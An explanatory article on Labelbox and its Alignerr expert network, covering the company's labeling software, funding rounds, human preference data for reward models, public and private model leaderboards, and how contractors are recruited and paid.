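# Labelbox and Alignerr: supplying human feedback data to frontier AI labs

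## Labeling software and venture funding, 2018 to 2023

Labelbox is a San Francisco company that supplies training data, tests and simulated practice environments to the developers of large AI models. It also sells businesses a platform for running AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Manu Sharma, Brian Rieger and Dan Rasmuson founded the company in 2018 with a much narrower product, a web application that teams used to label images for machine learning.

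### Data labeling and its early customers

Data labeling means attaching human judgments, such as a category, an outline or a rating, to data so that engineers can train or test a model on it. *Investing in Labelbox* (Levine, 2020), written when Levine's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invested in the company, uses the example of a model that finds weeds in a field. The engineers may have thousands of photographs, but these aren't marked to show which plants are weeds and which are crops. People who can tell them apart outline each weed in every photograph and pick its name from a list. Training then adjusts the model until its outlines and names come close to the human ones.

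Any drawing program can label a few dozen pictures, but with a hundred thousand pictures and fifty labelers, someone has to assign the work, prevent accidental duplication, spot careless labelers and track changes. The best tools of 2017 were desktop programs, Sharma recalled in First Round Review's *Labelbox's Path to PMF*, an interview published by one of the company's investors. Teams installed the program on every computer and used a thumb drive to transfer each person's share of the images. Companies that wanted something better built it themselves. This often took six months and cost as much as a million dollars, according to *A pickaxe for the AI gold rush, Labelbox sells training data software*, a 2018 launch article on the website of Kleiner Perkins, another investor.

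Sharma and Rieger had studied together at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, where Sharma experimented with neural networks for autonomous flight. Rieger later took a data science job at Boeing. Sharma worked at DroneDeploy, a startup that handles aerial data from drones, alongside Rasmuson, who led its developer platform. Sharma then moved to the satellite imaging company Planet Labs, whose AI team spent more than six months building labeling tools. When he and Rasmuson asked around in late 2017, they found 20 other companies doing the same.

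Some specialists told the founders that labeling needs varied too much between projects for a general product to work. More encouragingly, the technical chief of a medical imaging company listened to the pitch and tried to hire Rasmuson to improve his in-house tool. The seed funding announcement by Labelbox (2018) lists a fourth founder, Ysiad Ferreiras, chief operating officer at the launch. By April 2019, only Sharma, Rasmuson and Rieger were signing company posts as founders.

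Labelbox released a test version on Reddit's machine learning forums in January 2018 and charged $100 a month for extra capacity, raising the price to $200 within weeks. In the second month, the publisher Condé Nast approached the company and signed up for $20,000 a year. It wanted to match runway fashion to related items in its archive. Lytx, whose dashboard cameras are installed in half a million trucks, used the software to train models that spot unsafe driving. Doctors in Norway used it to mark polyps for a national colon cancer screening program. The insurer Allstate and the drug and farm-chemicals company Bayer had become customers by the end of the year.

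Sources disagree on how many customers Labelbox had in 2018. First Round Review counts 37 at the end of the year, while Sharma claimed over 5,000 in the launch article that summer. He was probably counting individual sign-ups, because Ferreiras said in the same article that hundreds of organizations had tried the free version. The lower figure fits better with revenue, which was only approaching an annual rate of $1 million in the first quarter of 2019.

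### The four products

Over the following years Labelbox split its software into four parts. Annotate, the original part, is where people label data. It has drawing tools, a queue that gives each labeler the next item, and charts that managers use to compare labelers or outside labeling firms.

In 2022 Labelbox released Catalog, which lets a business's engineers search its data and send only a selected batch to the labelers. A business with ten million images can rarely afford to label them all, and most of them would add little new information to its model's training.

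Labelbox's Model, introduced in early 2021, is a debugging tool. Engineers use it to compare their model's predictions with human labels and find the kinds of image on which the two disagree. Foundry, originally called Model Foundry, lets them run a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data and usable for many tasks) on their images or text before anyone has looked at them. They can choose a model from a list or, according to Labelbox's documentation, use their own.

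The four products form a loop. An engineer picks images in Catalog, has a foundation model label them in Foundry, sends them to people for correction in Annotate, then trains a model and checks its mistakes in Model. Those mistakes show the engineer what to look for next in Catalog. Sharma and Rieger (2022) used the trade term "data engine" for this loop in *Announcing our Series D*.

At first, Labelbox sold its software without labelers. In 2018 it wanted to work with any outsourcing firm its customers chose, without competing with those firms. By February 2020 it was offering an optional managed workforce, and that year it opened Boost, a marketplace for labeling services. These services were then a sideline to its software subscriptions.

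### Letting a model label first

Most of the savings that Labelbox advertised came from model-assisted labeling, in which people correct a model's labels instead of starting from an empty image. According to Labelbox's documentation, the customer first loads its images into Catalog and chooses an ontology, the list of categories and questions that labelers may use. It then creates a project, sends a batch of images to the project's queue, runs a model over the batch and imports the output as pre-labels, each tied to one image and one category in the ontology. Labelers see the suggested outlines when they open an image and keep, move or delete them. A pre-label counts as a finished label only after a person has reviewed and submitted the image.

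A hypothetical maker of farm equipment has 10,000 field photographs with six weeds in each, so it needs 60,000 outlines. At 20 seconds per outline, drawing them all by hand takes about 333 hours. If a model suggests the outlines first, a labeler can check each one in 4 seconds and redraw the poor ones at the full 20 seconds. If a quarter are poor, checking takes about 67 hours and redrawing 83, for a total of 150 hours and a saving of 183, or 55%. The saving depends heavily on the model. If three quarters of its outlines were poor, the company would save only about 17 hours, and beyond four fifths, drawing everything by hand would be faster.

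Labelbox claimed that its technology could reduce human effort by 80%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Labelbox raises $40M to automate data labeling in AI model development* (2021). A year later, Sharma and Rieger wrote that model-assisted labeling let customers cut labeling costs by over 50%. The company did not explain how it measured either figure. At the speeds in the example above, an 80% saving would require a model that made no mistakes, so the second claim is more plausible as a typical result.

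Customers could save more by having people check only some of the model's predictions. Labelbox's documentation advises sending reviewers the predictions in which the model has low confidence, since correcting those improves the model most. But a model can be confident and wrong, and those errors then enter the training data unreviewed.

### Measuring the quality of labels

Labelbox's *How to Measure Quality when Training Machine Learning Models* (2019) describes two kinds of labeling error. Labels are inconsistent when different people label the same thing differently, and inaccurate when they differ from what an expert would have marked. To measure consistency, the software gives the same image to several labelers and calculates how much they agree, a score Labelbox calls consensus. To measure accuracy, it mixes in items that an expert has already labeled, which Labelbox calls benchmarks,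 and compares each labeler's work with the expert's. Neither score is enough alone, because labelers can agree on the same mistake and benchmarks cover only the small part of the data that an expert has had time to label. A manager can also have trusted reviewers check some or all of the finished labels.

According to Labelbox's *Benchmark*, the first five items in a labeler's queue are always benchmarks, and the remaining benchmarks appear later in no guaranteed order. A manager therefore learns early who has misunderstood the instructions, though a labeler who knows the rule could take special care over the first five.

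Two people never draw exactly the same outline, so the software needs a measure of nearly the same. It uses intersection over union (IoU), the area that two outlines share divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = area of (A ∩ B) / area of (A ∪ B)

The result runs from 0, for outlines that do not overlap, to 1, for identical ones. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are aligned except that one is shifted 20 pixels to the right, they share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 20,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, for an IoU of 0.67. The boxes look close, so the measure is fairly strict.

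An image usually contains several objects. Labelbox's *Quality analysis* says the software pairs the two sets of outlines to maximize total IoU and gives every unpaired outline a zero. In its example, three trees match at 0.99, 0.99 and 0.97 and two outlines have no partner, so the score for trees is 2.95 / 5 = 0.59. The software then averages across categories with equal weight, so a correct answer to an easy question can mask bad outlines. If the labeler also answered one multiple-choice question correctly, for a score of 1.00, the image as a whole gets (0.59 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.795.

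Scores on multiple-choice questions, by contrast, can be lower than expected. A labeler who gets one of three two-option questions right scores 0.20, where most people would expect 0.33. Each wrong answer counts twice, once for the option the labeler chose and once for the correct option the labeler missed, so the score is 1 / 5.

A low score does not show whether the labelers or the instructions are at fault. In the 2019 guide, which uses photographs of jellyfish, one crowded picture scored 65% because the labelers' boxes and the benchmark's boxes included different amounts of the tentacles. Both choices were sensible, and the instructions did not specify how much to include. When many labelers do badly, the guide advises suspecting the instructions first.

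### Venture funding from seed to Series D

Labelbox raised five rounds in three and a half years. Investors expected machine learning teams to need one place for their training data, much as programmers keep their code on GitHub. Labelbox (2019) made this argument when it announced its Series A, and Levine made it in 2020. The company published the amounts it raised but no valuations, and it declined to give one to SiliconANGLE in 2021. The valuations in the table are estimates from Forge's *Labelbox IPO*, a page on a marketplace for shares in private companies. Forge derives them from Labelbox's certificates of incorporation and includes the newly invested money.

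| Date | Round | Amount announced | Lead investor | Forge's valuation estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | Seed | $3.9 million | Kleiner Perkins | $15 million |
| April 2019 | Series A | $10 million | Gradient Ventures (Google) | $43 million |
| February 2020 | Series B | $25 million | Andreessen Horowitz | $138 million |
| February 2021 | Series C | $40 million | B Capital | $266 million |
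| January 2022 | Series D | $110 million | SoftBank Vision Fund 2 | $823 million |

The amounts add up to $188.9 million, which Labelbox (2022) rounded to $189 million. The company's estimated value tripled in the eleven months before Series D, when investors were paying high prices across this market. In April 2021 the rival Scale AI, which sold finished labels as a service, raised $325 million at a valuation of $7.3 billion (Kahn, 2021, *Data-labeling company Scale AI valued at $7.3 billion with new funding*, *Fortune*). That was about 27 times the estimate for Labelbox two months earlier. Labelbox had a real business by then. Labelbox (2020) had claimed more than a hundred companies as users, and by January 2022 Sharma and Rieger wrote of hundreds, including Genentech, Warner Bros and Stryker.

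SPEEDA Edge puts Labelbox's Series D valuation at more than $1 billion, but TrueUp gives $0.9 billion and Forge $823 million. Forge's figure is the most reliable because it is based on corporate filings, although Forge also lists the round at $114 million, slightly above the announced sum. A news headline from the time, reproduced by Forge, described Labelbox as reaching "toward" a $1 billion valuation, which also suggests a figure somewhat below that.

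Another error is in Salestools (2025), which seems to have misdated the 2022 Series D. It reported a $110 million Series E in October 2025, at a valuation of $1 billion. Series D was for the same amount, and Forge lists no financing between January 2022 and October 2026, when Labelbox (2026) announced its actual Series E.

### Chatbots and the change in demand

In 2018, Ferreiras worried that ordinary companies would be slow to adopt AI. They did adopt it, but after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many no longer needed to train their own models, so they had much less data to label. Sharma later told Andreessen Horowitz that Labelbox took some time to understand that the world was moving from building AI models to "renting AI intelligence".

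The companies that built the rented models needed a different kind of human judgment. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. It can then continue a passage, but it is a poor assistant and may well respond to a question with a list of further questions. Post-training comes next and shapes how the model answers and acts. Some of it uses example answers that people have written in full, and some uses preference data, which are records of which of two or more outputs a person judged better.

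Developers use preference data in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters read a question with two answers from the language model and pick the better one, repeating this many thousands of times. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each answer a score. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model can score far more answers than people could read, but it also repeats the raters' mistakes across all those answers.

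This made a careful opinion about a piece of text worth more than an outline. Almost anyone can learn to outline a truck in an afternoon, and by 2023 foundation models could draw a usable first version. Judging which of two answers about a drug interaction is better requires knowledge of pharmacology, and two pharmacologists may disagree for good reasons. This work is also harder to check. For free text, Labelbox's software replaces IoU with a similarity score that allows for synonyms and rephrasing, but two answers can be very similar and both be wrong.

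The customers had changed too. Condé Nast had signed for $20,000 a year, but Sharma now described cloud companies and AI labs, which were spending billions, as the bigger opportunity.

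## Selling human feedback and evaluations to AI labs, 2023 to 2025

Labelbox entered the language model market with software. On September 12, 2023, it announced tools for businesses that wanted to adapt a large language model to their own needs and check its answers, as AIwire's *Labelbox Introduces LLM Solution to Help Enterprises Innovate with Generative AI* (2023) reported. In Fierce Network's *Google Cloud partner Labelbox introduces LLM solution for AI*, Sharma argued that validation by human experts was indispensable because the right output varied so much between businesses. Over the next two years, Labelbox moved from selling tools for this work to selling the work as a service.

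On April 9, 2024, Labelbox announced that it would run entire evaluations of AI models for Google Cloud customers. A business using Vertex AI, Google's platform for building AI applications, could choose criteria such as relevance or verbosity and start a job in minutes. Labelbox's workers then graded the model's answers and returned the results within days. According to Labelbox, Google Cloud chose the company after using its product internally.

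Work for AI labs had probably started by then. In July, Labelbox's *Product spotlight* (2024) described "quietly building and powering GenAI labeling during the last few quarters", which puts the start in late 2023 or early 2024. Sharma described the change, without dating it, on a podcast run by his investor, Andreessen Horowitz (Sharma and Bornstein, 2025, *AI's Unsung Hero*). He recalled that his sales, engineering and design teams all worked like those of a software company. He said the hardest part was deciding to try services at all, and that they settled it by building a minimal version to see what happened.

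### The data factory

Labelbox calls its combination of software, expert workers and quality checks a "data factory". The workers come from Alignerr, its network of contractors. Customers can use the software to run their own data factory or have Labelbox manage both the platform and the people, according to Labelbox's *The most complete data labeling platform*. Since November 2024, they have also been able to hire individual workers through a service called Alignerr Connect.

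Software customers pay a subscription, find their own labelers and bear the cost of labeling mistakes. When Labelbox sells finished records instead, it has to find and pay experts such as pharmacologists and redo whatever fails, because its *Plans and pricing* promises a quality guarantee. One large data order can bring in far more than a subscription, but each new order also means paying more people, while an extra software user costs almost nothing to serve. Demand is also uneven, so Labelbox needs experts who are available at short notice and whom it doesn't have to pay between projects.

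### One preference task from request to delivery

Suppose a lab finds that its chatbot gives poor advice about combining medicines and orders 5,000 comparisons of its answers. The main stages of this example follow Labelbox's descriptions of its process.

The lab selects preference ranking on the platform, which takes a few clicks according to Plushcap's *Labeling services at your fingertips*, a summary of a Labelbox post. The lab and Labelbox then write the instructions, which must define "better". The instructions might rank safety above completeness and give no credit for length alone. Labelbox assigns pharmacists to the project and has them test the instructions on a small batch.

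A pharmacist writes a question that a patient might ask, such as whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with the blood pressure drug lisinopril. The lab's model produces two answers, which the pharmacist reads side by side. Answer A warns that regular use can raise blood pressure and strain the kidneys. Answer B is longer and friendlier and tells the patient not to worry. The pharmacist rates each answer for accuracy, safety and clarity, chooses A and writes a sentence explaining why. Labelbox's editor can show answers from up to ten models at once, according to Plushcap's *Improve multimodal evaluations with enhanced arena style experience*. If the task includes rewriting an answer, an automated critic points out errors in the new text or code. Labelbox's *Product spotlight* (2024) introduced this feature in October 2024.

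Two more pharmacists compare the same pair without seeing the first verdict, and one of them picks B. A reviewer has to find out why. If the dissenter skimmed the answers, the reviewer discards that vote. If the instructions left the point open, the project staff revise them and send the affected pairs back. If the dissenter was careful and the instructions were clear, the most accurate record is the split vote. Labelbox measures disagreement across a project with statistics such as Krippendorff's alpha, according to Plushcap's *Inside the data factory*. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

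The lab receives a file in which each record contains the question, both answers, the votes, the ratings and the reasons. Labelbox advertises 24-hour turnaround, but an order this large would presumably arrive in batches.

### Training a reward model

The lab trains its reward model on these records. The usual formula turns the difference between the two answers' scores, r_A and r_B, into the chance that a rater prefers A:

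P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the reward model scores answer A at 2.0 and answer B at 0.8, the difference is 1.2 and the predicted chance that the pharmacist chooses A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.2)), or 77%. If the pharmacist does choose A, training widens the gap a little. If the pharmacist chooses B, training pushes the scores the other way more than three times as hard (0.77 / 0.23), because the model had given B only a 23% chance. The prediction depends only on the difference, so scores of 12.0 and 10.8 would also give 77%.

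The formula is also a reason for the lab to want to see split votes. If two out of three pharmacists prefer A, the gap that best fits their votes is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the supplier delivers only the majority's choice, the lab sees a clear win for A, and training can push the gap much wider than the pharmacists' opinions justify.

### Demonstrations, rubrics and reasoning steps

The lab learns from a preference which of two answers was better, but both may have been bad. For a demonstration, the pharmacist writes the whole answer and the lab trains its model to reproduce it. Writing an answer takes longer than comparing two, but it can teach the model something that was in neither of its own answers.

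A rubric is a list of criteria that a person or a model uses to grade an output. For the ibuprofen question, an answer might earn ten points for mentioning the kidneys, five for suggesting another painkiller and three for plain language. Labelbox's *Rubric evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a web application graded on five criteria, where excellent work scores between 42 and 46 points. Partly correct answers get partial credit. Once an expert has written the rubric, a language model can apply it to thousands of answers, and the lab can use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. The paper *Rubrics as Rewards* tested this approach in medicine and science, where there is often no simple right answer for a program to check.

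In *Building true RL systems*, Labelbox used an online shopping agent to compare rubric-based rewards with sparse rewards, which give the agent very little feedback along the way. Labelbox later summarized the result as a 300% advantage for rubrics. That figure comes from a single task, and such percentages can look dramatic when the weaker method scores close to zero. Rubrics can also miss serious errors. An answer can earn its ten points for mentioning the kidneys and still recommend a dangerous dose, unless the rubric's writer included a penalty for that.

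*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) presented a reasoning benchmark of 820 problems from Meta's AI lab. According to a Labelbox customer story, experts needed about 11 hours per problem, or roughly 9,000 hours in total, to write it, work out the answer, break the grading into criteria and review the result. Labelbox says in the same story that it produced the data behind the benchmark. Its *When benchmarks saturate, what comes next?* (2026) describes a smaller role, saying that Labelbox's team "helped contribute to the annotation effort".

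In mathematics and programming, labs also want to know where a solution went wrong. In November 2024, Labelbox added a feature for producing step-by-step reasoning data. An expert who checks each step can catch an error even when the model reaches the right answer by luck. A model can also reason correctly and still give a wrong answer. For Labelbox's *New Complex Reasoning Leaderboard* (2025), experts graded answers and reasoning separately. Every model answered the same 9% of the questions incorrectly, but no model reasoned correctly on only 7%. On at least 2% of the questions, experts approved at least one model's reasoning even though every model's final answer was wrong.

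### Labelbox Leaderboards

Labelbox launched public rankings of image, speech and video models on September 24, 2024. Its rival Scale AI had published rankings of language models that May, as SiliconANGLE's *Scale AI publishes its first LLM Leaderboards* (2024) reported. Labelbox began with media whose quality is largely a matter of human judgment. It later added leaderboards for reasoning about images and text, difficult math and computing problems, and agents that search the web or write research reports.

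Labelbox's *Image generation* reports that the image raters were Alignerr generalists and creative artists in the United States, with three assigned to each task. Labelbox's *Video generation* describes the same arrangement, and its criteria include realism, visible errors and how well the clip matches the prompt.

*Evaluating leading text-to-speech models* is the most detailed account of an early Labelbox test. Labelbox ran 500 prompts through six speech models. The prompts included a cheerful remark about fireworks and a military briefing full of coordinates and passwords. Three raters per prompt judged word errors, pronunciation, naturalness, background noise, rhythm and sensitivity to context, then ranked the six recordings. This should have produced 1,500 rankings, but the published counts and percentages imply about 1,414. A similar study of image models used only 100 images.

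Ranking so many outputs at once is tiring, and in December 2024 Labelbox announced in *Leaderboards* (2024) that it was switching to comparing outputs in pairs. Raters first compare all the models on half of the prompts. Labelbox then runs three or four smaller rounds, pairing models with similar scores, until the scores change by less than 10 points.

Labelbox turns the results into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. The formula has the same shape as the reward model's, with different units:

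Expected win rate of A = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B) / 400))

A model rated 100 points above its opponent is expected to win about 64% of the time. After each comparison, a model's rating changes by 32 times the difference between its result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and its expected chance of winning. A model therefore gains 16 points for beating an equal opponent, while a model with a 64% chance of winning gains about 12 if it wins and loses about 20 if it loses.

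The ratings below come from Labelbox's *Speech generation*, as of March 11, 2025. TrueSkill, a second rating method that Microsoft developed for Xbox Live, also takes uncertainty into account. The last column applies the Elo formula to the published ratings.

| Model | Elo | TrueSkill | Predicted win rate against ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | 1254 | 1119 | – |
| OpenAI TTS | 1119 | 1106 | 31% |
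| AWS Polly | 1103 | 1044 | 30% |
| Cartesia | 1043 | 1050 | 23% |
| Kokoro | 968 | 899 | 16% |
| Deepgram | 865 | 927 | 10% |
| Google TTS | 811 | 807 | 7% |
| XTTS-V2 | 694 | 797 | 4% |

ElevenLabs had a clear lead on Elo, but the order further down is less certain. OpenAI's 16-point lead over AWS Polly corresponds to an expected win rate of only 52%, and TrueSkill ranks Cartesia ahead of Polly and Deepgram ahead of Kokoro. Labelbox published no margins of error with the ratings.

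Labelbox last updated the image, video and speech leaderboards in June 2025, so they leave out every model released since. The most recent updates, from March 2026, are to two newer benchmarks, Implicit Intelligence and EchoChain, which tests how voice models handle interruptions.

### What human raters notice

The speech study is good evidence for using human raters, because an automatic test of word accuracy would have led anyone who cared how the voice sounded to the wrong product. Google's model had a word error rate of 3.36%, the third lowest of the six, but its voice was robotic. Raters put it last in 61% of rankings and found its naturalness low in 78% of cases. OpenAI's model made more word errors than Google's but received 43% of first-place rankings, more than any other model.

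Labelbox's *A comprehensive approach to evaluating text-to-image models* found a similar mismatch. An automatic score for sharpness, contrast and noise favored Google's Imagen 2, but human raters placed it first in only 11% of cases.

But an overall ranking also reflects the raters' tastes. In the image study, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 3 tied at 84.3% for matching the prompt. Stable Diffusion scored 85% for photorealism to DALL-E 3's 58%, and received 51% of first-place rankings to DALL-E 3's 38%. Someone who wanted illustrations for a children's book might reasonably have ranked DALL-E 3 higher.

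Developers can also tune a model to please raters. Chatbot Arena is a public site where visitors vote on answers from anonymous models. In a remark that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced in May 2025, Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged that the version of Llama Meta released ranked lower on the site than another version because Meta hadn't tuned it for the site. Labelbox also warned that Chatbot Arena's non-expert voters may favor engaging answers over intelligent ones. Paid experts with written criteria should be less easily swayed, but Labelbox offered no comparison between its raters and the site's voters.

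### Ranking possible customers

Labelbox also criticized Chatbot Arena for its commercial ties, but Labelbox's own ties are at least as close. Its leaderboards rank Google's models, while Google Cloud offers Labelbox's evaluations to customers and Google's venture fund Gradient led Labelbox's Series A. Meta, whose models Labelbox might also rank, is a Labelbox customer.

The published results don't suggest that Labelbox simply favored Google. Google's Imagen 3 came first for images in March 2025, according to Labelbox (2025), and Gemini 2.5 Pro led the reasoning leaderboard a month later. But Google's speech model came seventh of eight, and Imagen 2 had finished last of three. Subtler influence would be harder to detect because Labelbox chooses the models, the prompts and how to weight the scores.

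Labelbox sells datasets, so it also benefits when every model does badly. No model reached 75% on the reasoning test, and Labelbox concluded that there was a clear need for "more and more advanced datasets".

Labelbox's stated safeguards are new prompts that models are unlikely to have seen in training, standard instructions, three raters per task and separate results for each criterion. It added blind rankings for the reasoning test. Labelbox calls its raters independent, although it recruits and pays them. These measures guard against careless or biased raters, but not against bias from Labelbox's own interests. Outsiders could check the results if Labelbox published every prompt and vote, along with a list of the ranked companies that are also its customers. Labelbox promises transparency only where it wouldn't compromise "proprietary information".

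### Evaluation Studio and Applied Research

Private evaluations have less of this problem because the lab that pays for the results also uses them. On August 5, 2025, Labelbox (2025) launched Evaluation Studio, a private leaderboard that updates as experts submit ratings. A lab supplies its data and chooses what to measure, and Labelbox can set up the evaluation in as little as a day. Researchers can then compare a new version of their model with the previous version and with competitors' models, filter the results by language or dataset, and look for areas where the new version has become worse.

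Labelbox claimed that video evaluations had raised accuracy by 15% within three months for leading labs and that a voice team had sped up its development cycles by 35%. It did not name the customers or give the starting points, and the labs were presumably improving their models in other ways during those months. Labelbox also claimed 40% more "actionable insights" per week, which have no obvious unit of measurement.

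In November, Labelbox's *Bridging insight and innovation* (2025) introduced Applied Research, a group with three teams. The evaluation team builds benchmarks, including private ones used to find a model's weaknesses and decide what data to collect to fix them. The agent team designs rewards, tests and RL environments, which are simulated tasks for practice, for models that operate software. The robotics team records people steering robot arms by remote control and people handling objects while wearing cameras and sensors.

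Labelbox's published research relied much less on human raters than the first leaderboards had. For *Benchmarking deep research agents* (2025), academics with doctorates wrote questions and grading guides, a language model scored the reports, and people checked a sample. Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 77.55 out of 100, ahead of OpenAI's o4-mini with 71.46 and Claude 4 Opus with 69.05. The post does not give the number of questions and sometimes refers to OpenAI's entry as GPT-4.1, so the exact scores deserve little weight.

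*R-ConstraintBench* (Jain and Wetter, 2025) tested nine models on scheduling projects under up to 200 rules about which task must come before another. The harder sets added deadlines, equipment downtime and tasks that could not overlap. A solver first confirmed that every problem had a valid schedule, and a program checked the models' answers, so no human raters were needed. Each model had one attempt and no tools. The score is an average success rate that gives more weight to problems with more rules.

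GPT-5 came first with 0.792, followed by o3 with 0.572 and Grok 4 with 0.333. On abstract problems, o3 had scored 0.931, slightly better than GPT-5. When Jain and Wetter turned the problems into a data center move, with a single forklift and a three-person crew, o3 fell to 0.214 and GPT-5 only to 0.661. The drop in o3's score shows that doing well on abstract problems didn't guarantee success with practical ones, but the reason is less clear because the move changed the available resources as well as the wording.

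*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests whether agents respect wishes that a user leaves unstated. For example, someone who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space doesn't want to lose an active project or the only copy of a file. The test has 205 such scenarios, mostly modeled on actions available on an iPhone. One language model simulates the phone, and another grades the agent against a rubric with conditions such as checking for a backup before deleting anything. The agent passes only if it meets every condition.

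The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of the scenarios. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed and at least one had passed, so the result does not estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use. The grader was also a version of GPT-5.2 and could have favored its own family, although the researchers found that its verdicts closely matched those of human graders on a random sample.

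## Recruiting, paying and managing Alignerr's experts, 2024 to 2026

Labelbox was recruiting for Alignerr by about May 2024. A job ad on the recruitment site Wellfound, Labelbox's *AI Training for Technical Writers (Freelance, Remote)*, was six months old in November 2024. In July 2024, Labelbox told customers that the network was growing rapidly and covered nearly every major science, industry and language. Its members, whom Labelbox calls Alignerrs, are freelancers.

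### From application to payment

Applicants to Alignerr start by uploading a résumé, which the site uses to fill in a profile. Alignerr then checks their phone number and identity document. Applicants whose profiles meet its requirements usually then have a 15-minute interview with Zara, an AI interviewer that asks about their skills and experience. Alignerr forbids them to use AI tools during this interview. Some applicants also speak to a human, who may check their command of their native language. Alignerr gives no direct feedback after human interviews because it holds so many.

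Some applicants then take tests in a language or a specialist subject. In the network's early days they could not retake a test, according to Labelbox's *Alignerr FAQs*. Those who pass sign a contract, connect a bank or PayPal account and install Hubstaff, a program that records working time. They also join a Discord server for project messages and get an account on Labelbox's software. Alignerr warns them it is "completely normal" to find no projects there.

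The gaps arise because a lab collects records, trains its model on them and tests the result before deciding what data to order next. Alignerr's *Project Based Work* uses this cycle to explain why contractors may wait for a while and then have a great deal to do. New members can wait on a general list, and Alignerr tells them they are free to manage other commitments in the meantime. They can also apply for up to three advertised jobs at once. When a suitable project appears, the pharmacist receives an email with the pay rate and can decline. Accepting does not guarantee many hours, because Labelbox may hand out urgent work first come, first served.

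Alignerr chooses a payment method for each project. On hourly projects, it pays for recorded time. Labelbox's original timer paused after five minutes without activity in the editor, so a pharmacist who spent ten minutes reading a journal article in another window could go unpaid for five of them. On other projects, Alignerr pays a fixed sum for each record that completes review, each turn of a conversation or each hour of video submitted, however long the editing took. Under the strictest method, it pays only for accepted tasks, so an expert can earn nothing for a record that has gone through the whole review cycle. Reviewers always receive hourly pay, so the person who did a slow or rejected task bears its cost.

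The pay week runs from Monday to Sunday, and Alignerr promises to pay for approved work by the following Friday. Contractors who haven't been paid by then can file a billing ticket, according to Alignerr's *When do I get paid?*. The first payment can take longer because the payment company Stripe holds it for seven days, as Alignerr's *How to set up payments* explains. Work still in review on Sunday misses that week's payment. Either rule could make a payment seem late to a new contractor even when Alignerr is on schedule.

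### Alignerr Connect and Upcraft

Labelbox launched Alignerr Connect on November 13, 2024, for AI companies that want to manage their own raters (Labelbox, 2024). In the managed service, Labelbox's project managers pick the experts and run the work. A Connect customer searches the network by skill and experience, selects profiles and sends a request, which Labelbox staff follow up. Labelbox expanded the service in early 2025 (Labelbox, 2025).

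According to Labelbox's *Alignerr Connect*, customers can see candidates' interview transcripts, test scores and how much of their earlier work had to be redone. The interview with Zara therefore also helps Labelbox sell the applicant's services. Applicants can opt out of Connect when they fill in their profile.

Ideogram, which makes an image generator, used Connect to build a labeling team with its own screening criteria. In the launch announcement, Labelbox partly credited the service for Ideogram's first place on Labelbox's own image leaderboard.

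On February 10, 2026, Labelbox (2026) announced that it had acquired Upcraft, a company that made AI agents for sales teams. Labelbox wanted the agents to recruit and support experts and keep them engaged. Recruiting experts is similar to sales because both involve finding suitable strangers, writing to them and following up. Upcraft's co-founder Greg Caplan took on expanding the expert network.

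Pietro R., who runs a job site for AI trainers, argued in *Contractors Say Alignerr Now Mirrors Outlier After the Upcraft Deal* (2026) that unsolicited invitations from Alignerr now almost certainly come from an agent matching profiles, not from a recruiter who picked out the recipient. His account of the agents is more specific than anything in Labelbox's announcement.

### Registered experts and active ones

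Labelbox's figures for the size of the network are hard to reconcile. In *An economic report on the human expertise fueling frontier AI* (July 2025), Labelbox claimed "millions" of experts in more than 70 countries. Seven months later, the Upcraft announcement put the number at "over 1 million". Labelbox's website has claimed 2.6 million "contributors" in more than 40 countries and, in a later version of the same page, 4 million. An Alignerr job ad for project coordinators offers access to more than 16 million professionals, a figure that presumably includes many people who have never heard of Alignerr.

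None of these figures measures how many people are actually working. The services team oversees more than 250,000 hours of work a month, according to the coordinator ad. About 1,560 people working 160 hours a month each could do that much, or about 5,800 people working ten hours a week. The ad is undated and may leave out experts hired through Connect, but even five times 5,800 people would be less than 1% of 4 million.

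When Labelbox raised its total from 2.6 million to 4 million people, it still listed over 50,000 PhDs, 200,000 master's degrees and 85,000 licensed professionals. Either it did not update these counts, or very few of the 1.4 million people it added had these qualifications. PhDs would make up just over 1% of the network, compared with 11% in the economic report, so the two sources are very unlikely to describe the same group of people.

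Labelbox also advertises "the top 3% of data talent" and an acceptance rate lower than Harvard's. An acceptance rate depends heavily on who applies, so a low one may not mean that the people accepted are strong. The 3% claim is also inconsistent with the size of the network. Accepting one million people at that rate would have required 33 million applicants, and accepting four million would have required 133 million. The totals almost certainly include people who signed up without passing the selection.

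Some of the work is much less exclusive than the slogan suggests. Alignerr advertises its Data Labeling Specialist job as one that "anyone with attention to detail can do". Another of its ads, reproduced by Punto Convergente, a website of the Catholic University of Argentina, asks for good reading and writing but no experience with AI.

### Labelbox's economic report

Labelbox based the 2025 report on internal data. It did not give a sample size or say whether its percentages covered everyone who had registered or only people who had worked. By its figures, about 47% of contributors had a bachelor's degree, 33% a master's and 11% a doctorate. Another 5% had a two-year associate degree, and 4% had finished high school or passed an equivalent exam. Labelbox wrote that 80% had at least a bachelor's degree, but that figure leaves out the doctorates, which bring the total to 91%.

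The United States had the most contributors. Labelbox also reported heavy participation from the United Kingdom, Canada, India, the Philippines and Vietnam. The experts included programmers who checked code, linguists who judged tone, and doctors, lawyers and finance specialists who checked answers against the standards of their professions. A few philosophers worked on moral questions.

Labelbox said experts earned $35 to more than $125 an hour, with an average of $50 to $75 depending on field, difficulty and demand. About 20% earned over $90 and nearly 10% over $120. It also converted the hourly rates into annual full-time pay, equating $50 an hour with $100,000 a year. This assumes 40 paid hours a week for 50 weeks, which is hard to reconcile with Alignerr's own warnings about gaps between projects.

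### Advertised rates and effective hourly rates

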